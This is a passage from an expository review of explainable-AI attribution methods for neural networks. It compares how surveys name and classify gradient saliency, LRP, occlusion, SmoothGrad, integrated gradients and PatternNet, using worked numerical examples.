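Approximation-based methods replace the network with a simpler model, at least near one input. The saliency map appears in both this group and the backpropagation group because the gradient gives a linear approximation and a backward pass computes it. Backpropagation describes how a method gets its scores, while approximation describes what the scores represent, so a method can belong to both groups. LIME could also have appeared in both the approximation and perturbation groups, since it fits its linear model to the results of perturbations.

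Fong's thesis classes all these methods as "black-box" visualisations, which characterise a network without accessing its inner workings. The label fits what the heatmaps describe, which is a relation between input and output, but it doesn't fit propagation methods, which use the network's inner workings to compute them. Petsiuk and colleagues had used "white-box" for methods that rely on gradients, so a gradient-based saliency map can carry either label.

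### Gradients as small perturbations

Fong and Vedaldi also show how a gradient arises from deletion. If deletion means multiplying each pixel by its mask value, the response to a tiny amount of deletion is

$$\frac{\partial f(x_0 \odot m)}{\partial m}\bigg|_{m = \mathbf{1}} = \nabla f(x_0) \odot x_0.$$

This is gradient times input, which measures how fast the score falls as a pixel begins to fade to black. LRP's basic rule measures the same thing in a ReLU network, by the equivalence in the previous section. Larger fades give other familiar methods, as the strip shows.

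| What fades to black | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel alone, by a tiny amount | Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Each pixel alone, completely | Occlusion | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All pixels together, completely, with each credited for its part in the fall | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The first row is a rate for a complete fade, so all three rows have the same unit. The rows differ in how far the pixels fade and whether the pixels fade together. Fong acknowledges in a footnote that integrated gradients and similar averaging methods could count as perturbation-based. She classes them as propagation-based because they "more clearly evolved out of the propagation-based literature", a reason based on their history rather than on how they work.

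Mask optimisation is a perturbation method that also relies on gradients, because it learns the mask by following the network's gradient. Fong and Vedaldi describe this as "iterated gradients", since each step uses one backward pass and the mask accumulates information over many steps. It can therefore get stuck where a single gradient would also fail. If the search starts from the intact strip with a penalty of 0.4 per deleted pixel, it deletes nothing, because fading A or B does not change the score and fading C gives a benefit of only 0.3. If it starts from a black strip, it restores C and leaves A and B deleted, which is the best answer. Fong and Vedaldi started their own searches with a circular deletion large enough to suppress the score by 99%.

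The need for gradients also weakens Fong and Vedaldi's claim that their method is model-agnostic. It can't follow the gradient of a decision tree, whose output changes only in jumps, while RISE and LIME need only the model's output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) nevertheless describes perturbation-based methods, including optimised masks, as treating the network as a black box.

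### A perturbation method from 2025

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, use a second, small network to generate the masks for extremal perturbations. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired mask area, and returns the mask value for that pixel. The original method searches separately for each area, so the mask for 10% of an image may not contain the mask for 5%. The small network learns all areas from 2.5% to 20% together, and its masks grow more smoothly as the area increases.

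Byra and Skibbe can also train the small network that generates the masks to avoid regions covered by earlier masks. The network under study sometimes recognised an image from the object in one mask and from the object's usual surroundings in another. Different random starting weights for the small network could also produce masks that didn't overlap, although each was a plausible explanation. More than one region may therefore be sufficient for the same prediction.

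Byra and Skibbe define attribution in almost the same way as Fong and colleagues, but they divide the methods into perturbation-based, activation-based and propagation-based families. They move CAM and Grad-CAM from the backpropagation group to the activation-based family, which is close to Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 grouping, but keep LRP with the gradient as a propagation-based method. They classify RISE, meaningful perturbations and extremal perturbations as perturbation-based, although only RISE works without gradients.

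## The general surveys: Adadi and Berrada, Samek and Müller, and others, 2018–2021

From 2018, several research groups surveyed the whole field of explainable AI, often abbreviated XAI. Their schemes had to cover heatmaps as well as decision trees, extracted rules and typical training examples, so the difference between a gradient and a contribution was a minor detail. The surveys used different sorting criteria, and methods grouped together in one are often separated in another.

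### Influence methods

Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, introduced a young and fast-growing literature. They searched academic databases and preprints for terms such as "interpretable", "explainable" and "black box". This kind of search finds papers presented as work on explanation, but it can easily miss older studies of the same calculations that used different terms, such as the ecologists' comparisons of sensitivity methods.

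Adadi and Berrada sort methods along the three axes from the first section: built into the model or post hoc, global or local, and model-specific or model-agnostic. They then divide model-agnostic methods into four families. Visualization includes surrogate models and plots of how a prediction changes with a feature. Knowledge extraction turns a network into rules or a smaller model. Example-based explanation uses typical or contrasting cases. Influence methods estimate a feature's relevance by changing the input or the model's internal components and recording the effect.

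The influence methods are sensitivity analysis, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and feature importance. Saliency maps are listed separately, under methods for local explanation. Feature-importance explanations therefore fall into more than one category. Even a single calculation can fall under both, because the class saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is what Samek's group calls sensitivity analysis.

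LRP fits poorly among the influence methods because it only redistributes a score the network has already produced, without changing the input or the network. It also needs the activations and weights of every layer, so it isn't model-agnostic in the usual sense.

The influence family also groups three methods that measure different quantities. Here "feature importance" has its global, statistical meaning, which is the rise in error when one feature is shuffled. The table applies all three methods to the three-pixel strip from the first section, with brightnesses A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0.1. The shuffling row uses the network's own scores as the correct answers and gives the mean squared error for independent pixels with all brightnesses equally likely.

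| Influence method | A | B | C | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis (plain gradient) | 0 | 0 | 3 | Slope of the score at this strip |
| LRP (basic rule) | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Shares of this strip's score |
| Feature importance (shuffling) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.50 | Rise in error over all strips |

The last row is the same for every strip, so it can't explain why this one received a score of 1.3.

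### Samek and Müller's four groups

Samek and Müller's *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) introduces a book on explaining deep networks. It groups methods mainly by how they work, whereas Samek's earlier groupings separated them by what their scores meant.

| Group | What the researcher does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Approximates the network near one input with something simpler | LIME, SmoothGrad |
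| Local perturbations | Measures the network's response to changes in the input | Sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients, occlusion, prediction difference analysis, meaningful perturbations |
| Propagation-based approaches | Sends the output backward by rules that use the network's structure | LRP, deconvolution, guided backpropagation |
| Meta-explanations | Analyses many explanations together, or the concepts inside the network | Spectral relevance analysis, network dissection |

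The gradient and occlusion are in the same group because both describe how the output responds to a change in the input, which is tiny for the gradient and large for occlusion. Samek and Müller repeat the Berlin group's objection that sensitivity analysis explains a change in the prediction rather than the prediction itself. They add that the explanation can jump between nearly identical inputs, and that gradients in a deep network can "shatter", meaning the gradients at neighbouring inputs may look almost unrelated.

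The word "local" has a rather loose meaning in this group's name. It can refer to a change confined to one part of the photograph, such as an occluding square, which may change the pixels under it completely. It can also refer to a tiny change, as in a derivative, even if every pixel changes at once.

Grün and colleagues had put the gradient and deconvolution in one class because their backward passes are nearly identical. Samek and Müller separate them because propagation-based methods such as deconvolution build the network's internal structure into the explanation. Computing a gradient also takes a backward pass through every layer, but the result depends only on the network's outputs. A researcher without access to the weights could estimate it by changing each pixel slightly and rerunning the network. Deconvolution can't be estimated this way because its signal depends on how the layers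 produce the output.

The implementation invariance axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues defines this boundary more precisely. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients and occlusion scores but can have different deconvolution heatmaps. LRP is harder to classify because only some of its rules satisfy the axiom.

Samek and Müller prefer LRP partly because, they write, it does not rely on gradients and so avoids shattering and discontinuities. That may be true of the alpha-beta rule, but in a ReLU network the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input and so has the same discontinuities.

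Their argument about computation is stronger, because LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, while LIME takes several minutes to explain a single prediction by GoogleNet.

The methods in the propagation group produce two kinds of result. Samek and Müller say that LRP shows how much each feature contributed to the prediction, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation identify patterns in the input that relate to the output. A reader who knows only that a heatmap is "propagation-based" therefore can't tell whether its scores are meant to be contributions.

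Activation maximization also appears under local perturbations. Samek and Müller see it as the counterpart of Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbations, which look for the smallest change to a photograph that makes the score low, whereas activation maximization looks for the smallest change to a grey image that makes it high. The comparison is limited because only meaningful perturbations explain a particular photograph.

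### SmoothGrad, in two groups at once

Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 as a way to reduce the visual noise in gradient heatmaps. The researcher makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each copy, computes the gradient for each, and averages the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

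Here $S_c$ is the class score, $n$ is the number of copies, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With many copies, the strip's scores are as follows.

| Noise, σ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.74 |

In some of the noisy copies, A and B are dark enough to activate $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$, so both pixels receive some credit. C's score falls because the noise makes its brightness negative in many copies, which leaves the other unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3C)$, inactive. No real strip can be darker than black, so this part of the average describes the network's behaviour on impossible inputs.

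Samek and Müller describe SmoothGrad under surrogates because, like LIME, it samples the neighbourhood of the input. They say it doesn't use the model's internals but needs access to the gradients, so it can also count as gradient-based. They mention it again under local perturbations, as a variant of sensitivity analysis that uses averaging to address some of the gradient's problems. They list integrated gradients beside it, as a variant that averages along a path.

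The resemblance to LIME is closer than their brief explanation suggests. For Gaussian noise and a ReLU network, a standard identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x + \epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon \, S_c(x + \epsilon)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no gradient. It gives the slopes of the linear model that best fits, by least squares, the network's scores on the noisy copies. With many samples, SmoothGrad therefore gives the same answer as a LIME-like procedure that adds Gaussian noise to the pixels instead of hiding patches. A researcher could compute this answer from the network's outputs alone, although this would usually take many more samples.

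The chapter correctly lists SmoothGrad as both a surrogate method and a gradient-based method. SmoothGrad averages gradients, and the average is the slope of a surrogate. "Surrogate" describes what the scores represent, and "gradient-based" describes how researchers usually compute them.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2021), a longer review by Samek, Montavon and three colleagues, groups the methods differently. It has separate headings for local surrogates, occlusion, gradient averaging and LRP, and places SmoothGrad and integrated gradients under gradient averaging. SmoothGrad is no longer grouped with the surrogates, and gradients are separate from occlusion, but LRP still has its own heading.

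### Explanations of explanations

Unlike the other groups, the fourth, meta-explanations, analyzes existing explanations. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters finished heatmaps, and each cluster represents one strategy that the classifier uses.

Samek and Müller describe the use of spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps, on a classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The heatmaps for "horse" formed four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, it relied on a copyright tag, in portrait photographs in one cluster and landscape photographs in the other. Many of the horse pictures came from Flickr with such a tag, which the contest organisers had not noticed for years. The chapter compares classifiers like this one with Clever Hans,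 a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading the questioner's reactions.

SpRAy needs heatmaps from LRP or occlusion, so it isn't an alternative to them. The group also contains network dissection, which matches a network's units with human concepts, and a method that tests how important user-defined concepts are to a prediction. Both methods score units or concepts rather than pixels.

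The horse example also affects how researchers should compare the other groups. In the pointing game, a heatmap that correctly marks the copyright tag counts as a failure because the tag isn't part of the horse. Samek and Müller also accept that the perturbation test favoured by Samek's group can't by itself show which method is better, because a researcher can design a method to maximise the drop in the score, and occlusion comes close to doing so. They cite a different test, in which a network adds or subtracts two numbers hidden in a sequence. The correct relevance is known in this test, and LRP did better than occlusion.

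### Overlapping categories and two algorithms

Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues made the audience part of their definition of explainability in their 2020 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Samek and Müller had made a similar point with a medical example, in which a patient may need to hear only that a blood-sugar reading is too high, while a doctor may want to see an unusual relation between several readings.

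Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first separate transparent models from post hoc explanations. They divide the post hoc methods into text, visual, and local explanations, explanations by example, explanations by simplification, and feature relevance. One result can fit several of these categories. For example, a heatmap for a photograph is visual and local, and it shows feature relevance. The survey also has a second taxonomy for deep learning, so a method can appear in both.

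Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME and SHAP in different groups, although the two methods are closely related. They class LIME as simplification, because it fits a simple model, and SHAP as feature relevance. But LIME fits this model to give each feature a score, and Lundberg and Lee had shown that LIME and SHAP produce explanations of the same additive form. Kernel SHAP even computes its scores with a regression much like LIME's.

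Also in 2020, Das and Rad used a simpler scheme in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It groups methods by whether they explain one input or the whole model, which algorithm they use, and whether they are part of the model or can be applied to any model afterwards. It divides the algorithms into backpropagation and perturbation, which are nearly the two headings that Ancona and colleagues had used.

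Das and Rad define the backpropagation class as methods that rely on gradients passed from the output layer back to the input layer. This definition covers fewer methods than the name of the class does. Deconvolution and LRP run backward without altering the input, so they can belong only to the backpropagation class, but neither meets its definition as written.

They also distinguish algorithms by whether they focus on the input or on the model's parameters. That wording doesn't suit a saliency map, which shows the derivative with respect to the input, not the weights. SmoothGrad fits both categories because it perturbs the input and then backpropagates a gradient. The classification needs a category for combined methods, or a rule about which step determines a method's category.

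### Attribution as a type of explanation

In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues wanted to avoid overlapping categories. They object to an earlier survey by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues listing decision trees, saliency masks, sensitivity analysis and activation maximization together as "explanators". They argue that some of these are explanations and others are methods of producing explanations. For example, sensitivity analysis is a calculation that can produce a picture such as a saliency mask.

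Zhang and colleagues make a similar complaint about Samek and Müller's list, which includes explanations of learned representations, of individual predictions and of model behaviour, as well as explanations by representative examples. They argue that the list mixes the form of an explanation with how much of the model's behaviour it covers. A heatmap and a short rule can both explain one prediction, so readers can't tell an explanation's form from the label "individual prediction".

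Their own taxonomy therefore uses three separate dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Whether researchers change the network or its training | Passive (no change), active |
| Form of the explanation | Examples, attribution, hidden semantics, rules |
| Range of inputs covered | Local, semi-local, global |

Zhang and colleagues class feature-importance explanations as attribution, which they define as assigning "credit (or blame)" to the input features. Their examples are feature importance and saliency masks. The definition doesn't require the scores to add up to a particular total, so it is closer to Fong and Vedaldi's use of the word than to Sundararajan and colleagues' use. Zhang and colleagues use "hidden semantics" for the interpretation of units or layers inside the network, and "semi-local" for an explanation that covers a group of similar inputs.

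Zhang and colleagues also rank the four forms by explanatory power, with rules first, followed by hidden semantics, attribution and examples. They think an explanation should ideally be a logical rule, or something a person can turn into one. A saliency map is only a mask over an image, and the viewer has to infer that the network made its prediction because it focused on the marked part. Strictly speaking, they say, the map is an incomplete explanation.

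That warning is useful because a viewer can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct map. For example, a gradient map of the strip marks only C, even though C has the smallest share of the score. But the ranking is based on how explicit an explanation is, and an explicit rule can also misdescribe a network. An easy-to-read list of rules might match only 80% of a network's decisions.

Zhang and colleagues also require explanations to use terms that people understand. Their examples for photographs are patches of similar pixels and visual concepts such as colours, materials and objects. For text they give words, and for DNA, short recurring patterns called motifs. LIME's scores for patches meet this standard, but with a pixel-by-pixel heatmap, viewers have to group the pixels into something recognisable themselves.

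On these dimensions, most heatmaps are clearly passive, local and in the form of attribution. Concept attribution, which measures how much a human concept such as stripes matters to a network's predictions, fits less well. Zhang and colleagues regard it as the same form of explanation as a saliency map, with a wider range of inputs. But stripes are not an input feature, so concept attribution doesn't match their own definition of attribution. Samek and Müller had classed tests of user-defined concepts as meta-explanations, separate from all heatmaps.

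Within local attribution, Zhang and colleagues distinguish gradient-related methods from model-agnostic ones. The first label describes the calculation and the second describes which models the method can explain, so a method could fit both. For example, the meaningful perturbations method needs gradients, but Samek and Müller call it model-agnostic.

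## One method under many names, and why

The surveys and comparison papers published between 2015 and 2019 cover many of the same methods but often classify them differently. The table shows where six of these works place eight methods. "Plain gradient" here means the derivative of a class score with respect to the input, whether or not the researcher keeps its sign.

| Method | Samek and colleagues, 2015 | Grün and colleagues, 2016 | Ancona and colleagues, 2017 | Fong and Vedaldi, 2017 | Adadi and Berrada, 2018 | Samek and Müller, 2019 |
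|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity | Deconvolutional | Backpropagation-based | Backpropagation | Influence | Local perturbations |
| Deconvolution | Deconvolution | Deconvolutional | Backpropagation-based | Backpropagation | Not listed | Propagation-based |
| Guided backpropagation | Not covered | Deconvolutional | Backpropagation-based | Backpropagation | Not listed | Propagation-based |
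| LRP | Relevance | Deconvolutional | Backpropagation-based (gradient-based family) | Uses activations | Influence | Propagation-based |
| Integrated gradients | Not covered | Not covered | Backpropagation-based (gradient-based family) | Not covered | Not listed | Local perturbations |
| Occlusion | Not covered | Input modification | Perturbation-based | Edits the image | Not listed | Local perturbations |
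| Meaningful perturbation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Edits the image | Not listed | Local perturbations |
| Class activation mapping | Not covered | Deconvolutional | Not covered | Uses activations | Not listed | Not covered |

Some of the gaps in the table exist only because integrated gradients and meaningful perturbation were not published until 2017. In Adadi and Berrada's column, "not listed" means the method is not one of the three they name as influence methods. Fong and Vedaldi don't name their groups, so the table gives descriptions instead. Samek and Müller leave out class activation mapping but cite its successor, Grad-CAM, among the propagation-based methods.

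The gradient and LRP share a class in three of the six columns and belong to different classes in the other three. Ancona and colleagues put both in their broad backpropagation-based class, but their narrower gradient-based family includes LRP but not the plain gradient, because saliency maps drop the gradient's sign.

Another conflict concerns occlusion, which Samek and Müller put in the same class as the gradient. The other three groupings that cover both methods separate them. Ancona and colleagues group integrated gradients with deconvolution because both use a backward pass, while Samek and Müller group it with occlusion because both measure the network's response to a changed input.

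### The names of the plain gradient

The plain gradient is the simplest method in the table, but it has unusually many names. Baehrens and colleagues called it an explanation vector in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues called its absolute value a class saliency map in 2013. Samek and colleagues call it a sensitivity heatmap. Grün and colleagues label it "Backpropagation" in their software library, after the algorithm that computes it. Smilkov and colleagues call it a sensitivity map in the SmoothGrad paper. Molnar's textbook uses "vanilla gradient", and Metrics Lab's 2020 blog post *Interpretable Deep Learning Part II* also uses "vanilla" to distinguish the ordinary gradient from guided backpropagation.

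Captum, a library for PyTorch, calls the method "Saliency" and returns absolute values by default. iNNvestigate, a library for Keras, calls it "gradient" and keeps the signs unless the user asks for absolute values or squares. Tomsett and colleagues took the "gradient" scores from iNNvestigate, kept the largest magnitude among the three colour channels, and called the result sensitivity analysis. Simonyan and colleagues had called the same quantity a saliency map. Montavon and colleagues use "sensitivity analysis" for the squared derivatives.

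These differences can change which pixel seems more important. Suppose the derivatives for the red, green and blue channels are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 at pixel P, and 0.6 for every channel at pixel Q.

| Calculation | Pixel P | Pixel Q | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed derivatives | 0.2, −0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | "Gradient" in iNNvestigate |
| Absolute derivatives | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | "Saliency" in Captum |
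| Largest absolute derivative | 0.9 | 0.6 | Saliency map (Simonyan and colleagues), sensitivity analysis (Tomsett and colleagues) |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.93 | 1.04 | Sensitivity heatmap (one version used by Samek and colleagues) |
| Sum of squares | 0.86 | 1.08 | Sensitivity analysis (Montavon and colleagues) |

P ranks above Q by the largest absolute derivative but below it by either of the last two calculations. Two papers could therefore report a "sensitivity analysis" of the same network and photograph but rank these pixels in opposite orders. In a grey image, which has one channel, absolute values and squares rank the pixels in the same order, but squaring exaggerates the differences. If one pixel's derivative is three times another's, its share of their total is 75% with absolute values and 90% with squares.

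Dropping the gradient's sign is sometimes reasonable. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark background can both be evidence for "ball", although the gradients have opposite signs. They found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

A paper's heatmap can also be inconsistent with its formula. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) defines the result of sensitivity analysis as the squared derivative and calls it "relevance or importance". But its example heatmap uses blue for negative influence. A square can't be negative, so the heatmap must show some other quantity.

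The libraries also classify the plain gradient differently. Captum keeps all these methods in its attribution module, including the plain gradient, which it calls "Saliency". Its documentation describes "Saliency" as a "baseline approach" to attribution, where "baseline" means a simple method for comparison, not a reference input. iNNvestigate sorts methods under the headings "function", "signal" and "attribution". It puts the plain gradient under "function", and LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input under "attribution".

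LRP is also grouped and named inconsistently. Captum's code classes it as a kind of gradient-based attribution, although LRP's inventors stressed that it does not use gradients. The word "relevance" doesn't always refer to LRP. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes an R library, uses "relevances" for the scores from both LRP and gradient times input.

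### Lists of synonyms

The SmoothGrad paper gives "sensitivity map", "saliency map" and "pixel attribution map" as names for pictures made with occlusion or gradients. Molnar's longer list, from the first section, begins with the same three names in the same order. Molnar may have started from the SmoothGrad list, but the matching order is only circumstantial evidence.

Both lists describe real usage, but the names are not fully interchangeable. "Gradient-based attribution", one of Molnar's additions, can't be another name for an occlusion map, because occlusion doesn't use a gradient. Ranking features by sensitivity can even give the opposite order to ranking them by contribution, as in the investment example from the first section.

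*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) describes attribution maps and saliency maps as technically "synonyms", and lists relevance scores, feature contributions and importance maps as other terms for the same concept. But it finds that researchers more often use "saliency map" for methods that rely on activations inside the network, such as class activation mapping, and "attribution map" for methods that carry the gradient back to the input.

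By that convention, the class saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues would be an attribution map. LRP would produce saliency maps, because the survey classes it as activation-based. iNNvestigate, however, lists LRP under attribution.

### What each word can mean

Some of these words have other meanings outside the lists. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), for example, describes sensitivity analysis as a check that a model's behaviour stays stable when someone deliberately disturbs its data. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* has a table that includes a metric called Sensitivity, which tests the stability of an explanation, and Ancona's Sensitivity-n, which tests how well an explanation matches the model.

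| Word | Meaning | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Derivative of an output with respect to an input | Hashem |
| Sensitivity | Size of that derivative, without its sign | Samek and colleagues |
| Sensitivity | Drop in the output from covering part of an image | Zeiler and Fergus |
| Sensitivity | One input's share of the output's variance | Variance-based analysis in engineering |
| Sensitivity | Change in a model's behaviour when its data change | *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* |
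| Sensitivity | Change in an explanation when the input changes slightly | Metric in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* |
| Sensitivity | A condition that the scores should meet | Sundararajan and colleagues, Ancona and colleagues |
| Saliency | Rise in training error from deleting a weight or an input | Le Cun and colleagues, Mørch and colleagues |
| Saliency | How conspicuous a location in an image is | Research on human vision |
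| Saliency | Absolute gradient of a class score | Simonyan and colleagues |
| Saliency | The input value itself | Montavon and colleagues |
| Saliency | The regions a network uses to produce its output | Fong and Vedaldi |
| Saliency | Any set of scores for pixels | Tomsett and colleagues |
| Attribution | Division of the difference from a baseline output among the features | Sundararajan and colleagues |
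| Attribution | Any score for a feature, with or without a baseline | Ancona and colleagues |
| Attribution | The task of finding the parts of an input responsible for an output | Fong and colleagues |
| Attribution | A form of explanation, as opposed to rules or examples | Zhang and colleagues |
| Local, global | About one decision, about the whole model | Schwalbe and Finzel |
| Local, global | About tiny changes, about a comparison with a baseline | Ancona and colleagues |
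| Local, global | About details of an object, about all its features | Samek and colleagues |
| Local | Valid for inputs close to one image | Fong and Vedaldi |
| Local | Tiny, or confined to one part of the input | Samek and Müller |

A single paper may use a word in more than one way. Samek and colleagues reserve "relevance heatmap" for LRP, but they also call the signal that deconvolution sends backward a "relevance signal". In their comparison, they say that this signal has no clear relation to the output.

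### Why the names multiplied

Samek and Müller write that explainable AI has no universally agreed formal definition of an explanation. Ancona and colleagues say a comprehensive comparison is lacking partly because researchers formulate the problem in slightly different ways. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* attributes the inconsistent terms in its field to the absence of a focused review. This explanation is less convincing, because Grün and colleagues tried to establish a shared terminology for image networks in 2016, but their "deconvolutional" class added to the confusion.

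One well-documented cause of the inconsistent naming is that researchers borrow words from other fields. Mørch and colleagues, for instance, applied "saliency" to inputs, citing research on pruning. Samek and Müller later cited that paper as an example of sensitivity analysis, alongside papers by Baehrens and colleagues and Simonyan and colleagues. The maps in the Mørch paper describe a whole dataset, estimating how much the training error would rise if an input were removed. The other two papers use the gradient to explain single predictions, but Baehrens and colleagues keep its sign and Simonyan and colleagues drop it.

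Names also describe different aspects of a method. "Guided backpropagation" describes a procedure, "heatmap" a result, and "attribution" implies a claim about what the scores mean. Metrics Lab calls Grad-CAM a "gradient-based saliency method" in a post about attribution methods, so one method gets all three kinds of label. We can only infer that this habit caused much of the confusion, since researchers rarely explain why they chose a name.

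Differences in sorting criteria are easier to document, because surveys usually state their criteria. Ancona and colleagues sort methods by how they compute scores, and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* sorts them by which information from the network they use. The first therefore classifies LRP as backpropagation-based, and the second classifies it as activation-based. Both labels are accurate, because LRP sends a signal backward and uses the activations to divide it.

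Mathematical proofs show that some methods with different names give the same scores, so one set of scores can have several names. Tomsett and colleagues used gradient times input in their experiments because it was simpler to compute than LRP's epsilon rule and equivalent to it for their network, which used ReLUs and had no biases. They could have labelled the same heatmaps "LRP". Such equivalence does not explain why "sensitivity analysis" can refer to different sets of scores.

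Researchers who invent a method often write surveys that include it. All five researchers who wrote the 2015 comparison had worked on LRP. Four of them, Samek, Montavon, Müller and Sebastian Lapuschkin (listed on the 2015 comparison as Sebastian Bach), also wrote iNNvestigate with six others. Whether authorship influenced the classifications can only be inferred, but inventors do tend to describe other methods in terms of their own. Samek and Müller write that the LRP framework can also express DeepLIFT and excitation backprop, while Lundberg and Lee include LRP and DeepLIFT in the class of methods that leads to SHAP. Fong and Vedaldi, who explain networks by deleting parts of an image, derive gradient times input from a very small deletion.

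But loyalty to one's own method can't explain everything. Müller also co-wrote the explanation-vector paper by Baehrens and colleagues and one of the proofs that LRP's basic rule can equal gradient times input, so he helped develop methods on both sides of the dispute. And although Grün's group, Ancona's group, and Adadi and Berrada had invented none of the eight methods in the first table, their classes still conflict.

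Copying between surveys may also create new names. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* has a family of "impact level methods", which contains sensitivity analysis, "hierarchical correlation propagation" and feature importance metrics. Both the definition and the list closely match Adadi and Berrada's influence methods, so "hierarchical correlation propagation" is probably layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The wording suggests that the term was translated into another language and back, which would have renamed LRP by accident.

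### Whether the loose names do harm

Researchers who use "saliency map" and "attribution map" as synonyms have a reasonable argument. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* points out that all these methods are meant to produce an array with one weight, or score, per pixel. Researchers can run some tests, such as deleting the highest-ranked pixels or checking whether the highest score lies on the object, without knowing what the scores are supposed to measure. A common word is convenient for such tests, and Tomsett and colleagues use "relevance" for the scores of every method they compare.

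Other researchers insist that the quantities differ. Samek and colleagues write that, strictly speaking, partial derivatives do not explain a classifier's decision. Ancona and colleagues distinguish "local" from "global" attributions and say they serve different tasks. Local attributions can help someone construct an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to an input that makes a network fail. Global attributions are usually what people want from an explanation. Ancona and colleagues add that the two converge when the model is linear, but the two give opposite rankings in their own linear investment model. The global methods they compare do converge with one another in a linear model.

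*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a case where the difference affects a scientific question. It uses the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions, so small differences in starting values can grow quickly. According to the paper, LRP is better suited to checking which variables the network relies on than to finding where the system itself is unstable. A scientist who read an LRP heatmap as a sensitivity map might therefore look for instability in the wrong place.

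A writer can use loose wording and still understand the difference between the quantities. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* calls the squared derivative "relevance", but it also warns that sensitivity analysis shows the slope of the output and does not explain the classification. Confusion is more likely when a paper gives only the label, because readers can't tell whether "sensitivity" means the calculation that ranks pixel P first or the one that ranks Q first. These examples show ambiguous and sometimes contradictory descriptions, but they don't show how often such descriptions have led to wrong decisions.

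## Grouping methods by what their scores mean, 2017–2025

Starting in 2017, several researchers grouped methods by the quantity they compute instead of the algorithm they use, or tested whether the scores mean what the methods' inventors claimed. Some of the results separated methods that most earlier taxonomies had grouped together.

### Function, signal and attribution

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) groups explanations by whether they describe the function, the signal or the attribution. The function is the operation the network performs on its input. The signal is the part of the input that carries information about the output. The attribution is how much each component of the signal contributes to the output.

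They illustrate the difference with a linear model of two inputs. It works like a recording with two microphones, where one picks up a voice and a hum and the other picks up only the hum. If $y$ is the voice and $\epsilon$ the hum, the inputs are

$$x_1 = y + \epsilon, \qquad x_2 = \epsilon.$$

The model recovers the voice by subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$, so its weights are 1 and −1. The hum is a distractor, a part of the data that has no information about the desired output and that the model has to cancel. If the voice is 1 and the hum is 2, then $x_1$ is 3, $x_2$ is 2, and the output is 1.

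| Quantity | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Function (the gradient) | 1 | −1 |
| Signal | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution (gradient times signal) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, or basic LRP | 3 | −2 |

The two weights have the same size, although the second microphone records no voice. If the hum were twice as loud at the second microphone, the model would need weights of 1 and −0.5, so the gradient would change even though the voice reached the microphones as before. The gradient-times-input scores add up to the correct output of 1, but they include 2 and −2 for hum that the model cancels. Kindermans and colleagues think that such scores explain why heatmaps from LRP's basic rule look noisy.

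"Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution" (2017) classes the gradient as an explanation of the function, deconvolution and guided backpropagation as attempts to show the signal, and LRP as attribution. Samek and colleagues had separated the same three kinds of heatmap in 2015 but found no clear meaning for deconvolution's scores. In the new scheme, deconvolution is meant to show the signal, but it fails to do so even in the microphone example. The model in that example is linear and has no ReLUs, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation both reduce to the gradient and return (1, −1) instead of the signal's direction, (1, 0).

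The weights alone can't identify the signal. Both (1, 0) and (2, 1) give the correct output of 1 when multiplied by the weights, and so do infinitely many other candidates. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the signal's direction from training data:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}.$$

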